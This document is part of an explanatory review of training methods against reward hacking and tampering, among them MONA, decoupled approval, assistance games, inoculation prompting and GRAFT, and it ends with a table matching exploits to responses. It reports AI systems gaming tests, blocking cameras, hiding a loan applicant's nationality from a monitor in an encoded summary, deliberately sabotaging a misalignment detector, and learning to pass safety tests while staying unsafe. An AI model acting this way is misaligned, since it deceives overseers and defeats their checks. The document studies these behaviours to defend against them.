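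Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled versions avoided it and still performed the task well, even though the approval signal contained no information about tampering. This is useful because evaluators can't be expected to recognise every form of tampering in advance.

The guarantee requires the corruption to affect all questions equally. If the system persuades the evaluator that pressing the button is good, only questions about the button gain extra points, and training reinforces pressing it. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, the system learns nothing. The details of the algorithm also matter. One version asked about some actions more often than others, and without a correction for this, the system ended up tampering.

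A more practical limit is that evaluators must judge an action without seeing what happens. The researchers used an artificial approval signal that always reflected long-term consequences correctly, so their experiment didn't test whether people could make such judgements.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, focused on exploits that need several steps. A robot might cover a camera and later claim credit for work it hasn't done. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to the value of the present action,

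$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

so the reward for the false claim also reinforces covering the camera. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, counts only the present step:

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate, made without observing the results, of how useful the action will be later. Suppose covering the camera earns nothing by itself but lets the robot score 2 points afterwards instead of 1. Ordinary training favours covering it. MONA would reward covering it only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

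Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each, and the third was a small grid game.

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What the researchers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming task, then write code that passes them | Valid tests so simple that passing them was trivial | Varied tests that represented the whole task |
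| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | A summary that secretly encoded the applicant's nationality | A summary and decision that didn't use nationality |
| Move a block to score while a camera watches | Blocking the camera, then scoring twice | Scoring once |

Training with MONA avoided the exploit in each setting without any information identifying it. In the programming task, the researchers compared ten training runs of each method. Ordinary training earned higher rewards, but it did badly on high-quality tests that the model hadn't seen, and MONA did much better on them. A developer who compared only the rewards would therefore have wrongly chosen ordinary training.

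The loan task is a small version of Christiano's fork. Nationality helped predict how a loan would perform, and a monitor looked for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the model to keep using the information but hide it from the monitor. With MONA, the step that wrote the summary received no reward for a better-scoring decision later, so training did not encourage the model to pass on a secret code.

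Farquhar and colleagues found that an overseer's predictions of whether an action will help could work well even when noisy, though better predictions produced better systems. But when approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step exploits could return. The overseer can therefore take as long as needed to make the prediction, even running a prediction market or a research project, but can't wait to see how the action turns out.

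MONA doesn't stop exploits that fit into a single step. A flattering answer earns approval immediately, and training can still reward the system for misleading the overseer about its current proposal. Making the steps very long would bring back much of the original problem, because an exploit that once took several steps could fit inside one.

MONA's main drawback is that a system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems available in January 2025, because the possible harm was too small to justify the loss in performance. That argument is weaker for agents that can break out of a test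 environment and attack another company.

### Treating approval as evidence

The methods so far still aim to maximise approval. A different approach is to build a system that tries to give people what they want but is unsure what that is, so it uses their feedback as evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues, including Dragan, studied this arrangement, now known as an assistance game.

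In theory, it removes the motive for faking feedback, because the system learns nothing from a signal it has manufactured. Suppose the robot hand starts with a 50% estimate that its grasp is good. People with a clear view approve 90% of good grasps and 20% of bad ones, so approval raises the estimate to 82%. If the hand blocks the camera, people approve 90% of grasps of either kind. The robot takes this into account, so approval leaves the estimate at 50%. The robot gains nothing by blocking the view and loses a chance to learn whether the grasp was good.

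The same uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Asking first, and dropping the plan if the user objects, is worth 6 if the user is always right. If the user is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$6-10e$$

This is still better than acting at once as long as the user is wrong less than 40% of the time.

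Some practical evidence suggests that such systems can be useful. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants this way in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible building goals. The assistants reduced the number of actions people needed to complete a building. The experiment tested helpfulness, so it provides little evidence about whether the approach prevents tampering in capable systems. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to consider what many different users might want as well as what to do.

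An audience member at Christiano's talk suggested an approach of this kind. Christiano was interested in training methods that avoid the problem, but replied that the prior and the observation model both have to be right. The prior is what the system believes about people's wishes before it sees any feedback, and the observation model is the rule for turning people's behaviour into evidence about those wishes.

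The robot hand example shows what happens if the observation model is wrong. Suppose the robot's model leaves out the possibility that its hand can block the camera, and always assumes that people approve 90% of good grasps and 20% of bad ones. After three approvals of a grasp that nobody could see, the robot calculates a 99% probability that the grasp is good. It will keep blocking the camera because its model implies that people want this. A wrong estimate of human error can also cause trouble. In the earlier example, a system that estimates that the user is wrong half the time will act without asking.

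A bad prior can be worse, because evidence cannot correct some mistakes. If a restaurant assistant gives zero probability to its user caring about other diners, no complaint will change that belief. In their work on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues similarly found that even a learner that used rewards only as evidence could suffer a large loss when it had no uncorrupted source to compare them with.

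In an assistance game, the developer therefore has to describe people correctly instead of rewarding the right behaviour. That may still be progress, but the developer would need a good account of how people make mistakes, and flattery and deception work by causing mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### Permitting the exploit during training

If developers can't stop a model from finding an exploit, they may be able to change what it learns from the exploit. Inoculation prompting, which reduced misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, is meant to do this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explicitly requested the bad behaviour during training. For instance, if the training examples contain code written to fool the tests, the researchers add an instruction to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests." They leave the instruction out when people use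 the model. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings.

One reason it works is that training on a response changes a model less when the model was already likely to give that response. In the simplest case, where a model is trained to imitate one of two possible responses, the push towards that response is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose the model would cheat 5% of the time under normal instructions and 80% of the time when told to cheat. The push from an example of cheating is then proportional to 0.95 under the normal instructions, but only 0.20 when the model is told to cheat. The model also learns to associate cheating with being asked to cheat.

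According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a misaligned model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study deliberately built a weak tool when asked to help detect misalignment. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when programming. Strict warnings against exploiting rewards, the opposite of inoculation prompting, increased the misalignment. Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training Claude.

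The warnings may have backfired because the model found the exploits anyway, so every rewarded exploit also rewarded it for disobeying an instruction. A warning that prevented the exploit wouldn't have this effect. The result is therefore not an argument against giving clear rules to a model that has finished training, and such rules reduced cheating in several of the tests described earlier.

Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't make the cheated work more useful, and a model that takes the shortcut during training isn't practising the task. In Ward and colleagues' number puzzle, inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles honestly than one trained with the researchers' method. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well. A user's instructions could also resemble the permission given in training,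 and the model may then cheat as it learned to.

### Removing what the model learned from cheating

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, lets a model learn to cheat but tries to store the cheating behaviour where the researchers can delete it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published a summary, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), on October 19. Most of the researchers worked in MATS, a research training programme, and one co-author was from Anthropic.

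1. The researchers add two small groups of new parameters to a model, one to keep and one to delete later. The rest of the model stays fixed.
2. The model attempts tasks with both groups switched on, and a monitor looks for cheating.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the group that the researchers will delete. Otherwise it changes both groups.
4. The model also practises without the group to be deleted, usually on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it works properly without it.
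5. After training, the researchers delete that group.

The monitor never changes the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. Before the deletion, the model used tests that always pass in up to 38% of its attempts at the number puzzle. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Sending what the model learned from flagged attempts to the deleted parameters helped reduce cheating, because when the researchers ignored the monitor during training and then deleted the same parameters, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

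GRAFT also prevented exploits that the monitor couldn't recognise. On the puzzle, the model never used them, probably because the detectable exploit already earned full reward. A penalty, by contrast, made that exploit unrewarding and gave the model a reason to find another. This explanation doesn't cover all of the experiments, and the researchers aren't sure what else is responsible.

They also tried a version of GRAFT on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the model 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. It never cheated, while a model trained on recordings with all the cheating removed cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods kept cheating below roughly 5%, so GRAFT had little room to do better.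 The researchers trained only one model per method, and users sometimes want a model to cheat when they tell it to.

GRAFT often reduces performance somewhat. The deleted parameters may hold useful skills as well as exploits, and if the full model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT can also fail if undetected exploits have little in common with the detected ones. Tests so far have used small models and simple monitors with predictable blind spots. An AI judge makes less predictable mistakes, and nobody has yet shown how well GRAFT works with one.

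Other new methods don't require anyone to detect an exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes one that uses a language model's ability to predict the words of its instructions as well as its answer. The method penalises changes to the predictions about the instructions during training. This is meant to preserve the model's original understanding of the task while leaving it free to improve its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating rates of up to 100%, the method kept the rate below 3%. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that steers training towards regions where the reward is more likely to be accurate. Both methods could complement a monitor, but neither would correct a false log.

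### Withholding the model

Developers can also decide not to release a model. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

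In 2023, Christiano predicted that developers would carry on even if a language model threatened to kill an evaluator's family over a bad rating. OpenAI was more cautious when it gave up a release because of test results, but that decision applied to only one model, and the company kept developing others.

Withholding a model from release protects the public and avoids the problem with penalties, because it doesn't teach the model anything. But the developer loses income and the public goes without a useful product. The model can still do damage inside the company if staff use it to write code or run experiments. The decision to withhold also depends on tests that a model that deceived more carefully might have passed.

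Retraining models against a safety test can make the test less reliable. Suppose a developer retrains 100 models that failed the test. Forty become honest and pass, forty learn only to behave well in the test and also pass, and twenty fail again. Only half of the models that pass are safe, even though the test might have been quite reliable before the retraining. A developer should therefore keep some tests out of retraining and use them once, before release.

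GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. This is encouraging because another company made the benchmark, but a model that recognised the tests could also have scored well.

### Matching the response to the exploit

Christiano said that none of the options he knew of seemed great, though many were plausible. Most address only some kinds of exploit, so developers will usually need several at once. They should first repair the faulty test or unclear instruction that made the exploit possible. The matches in the table are inferences from how each method works, since no experiment has compared all the methods.

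| Exploit | Response to consider first | Why it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Critiques, or ratings given after people learn the consequences | A better-informed evaluator can mark down a single flattering answer | Some users never regret being flattered |
| False reports of success | Debate, along with direct checks of some outcomes | An opponent gains by exposing a false claim | Both debaters may rely on the same false evidence |
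| Gamed checks that a monitor sometimes catches | Inoculation prompting or GRAFT | Neither rewards the model for hiding from the monitor | Exploits that differ from the known ones may survive |
| Altered logs or sensors | Independent records and MONA | The overseer judges the tampering before it pays off | The change may look useful in advance |
| Actions that raise every score | Decoupled approval | An action can't improve its own feedback | Tampering may favour particular answers |
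| Pressure on people to give better feedback | Assistance games | Feedback that the system has manufactured is worthless as evidence | The system may have a wrong model of human error |
| Serious misbehaviour with an unknown cause | Withholding the model | It limits harm while people investigate | Internal use continues, or retraining only teaches the model to pass |
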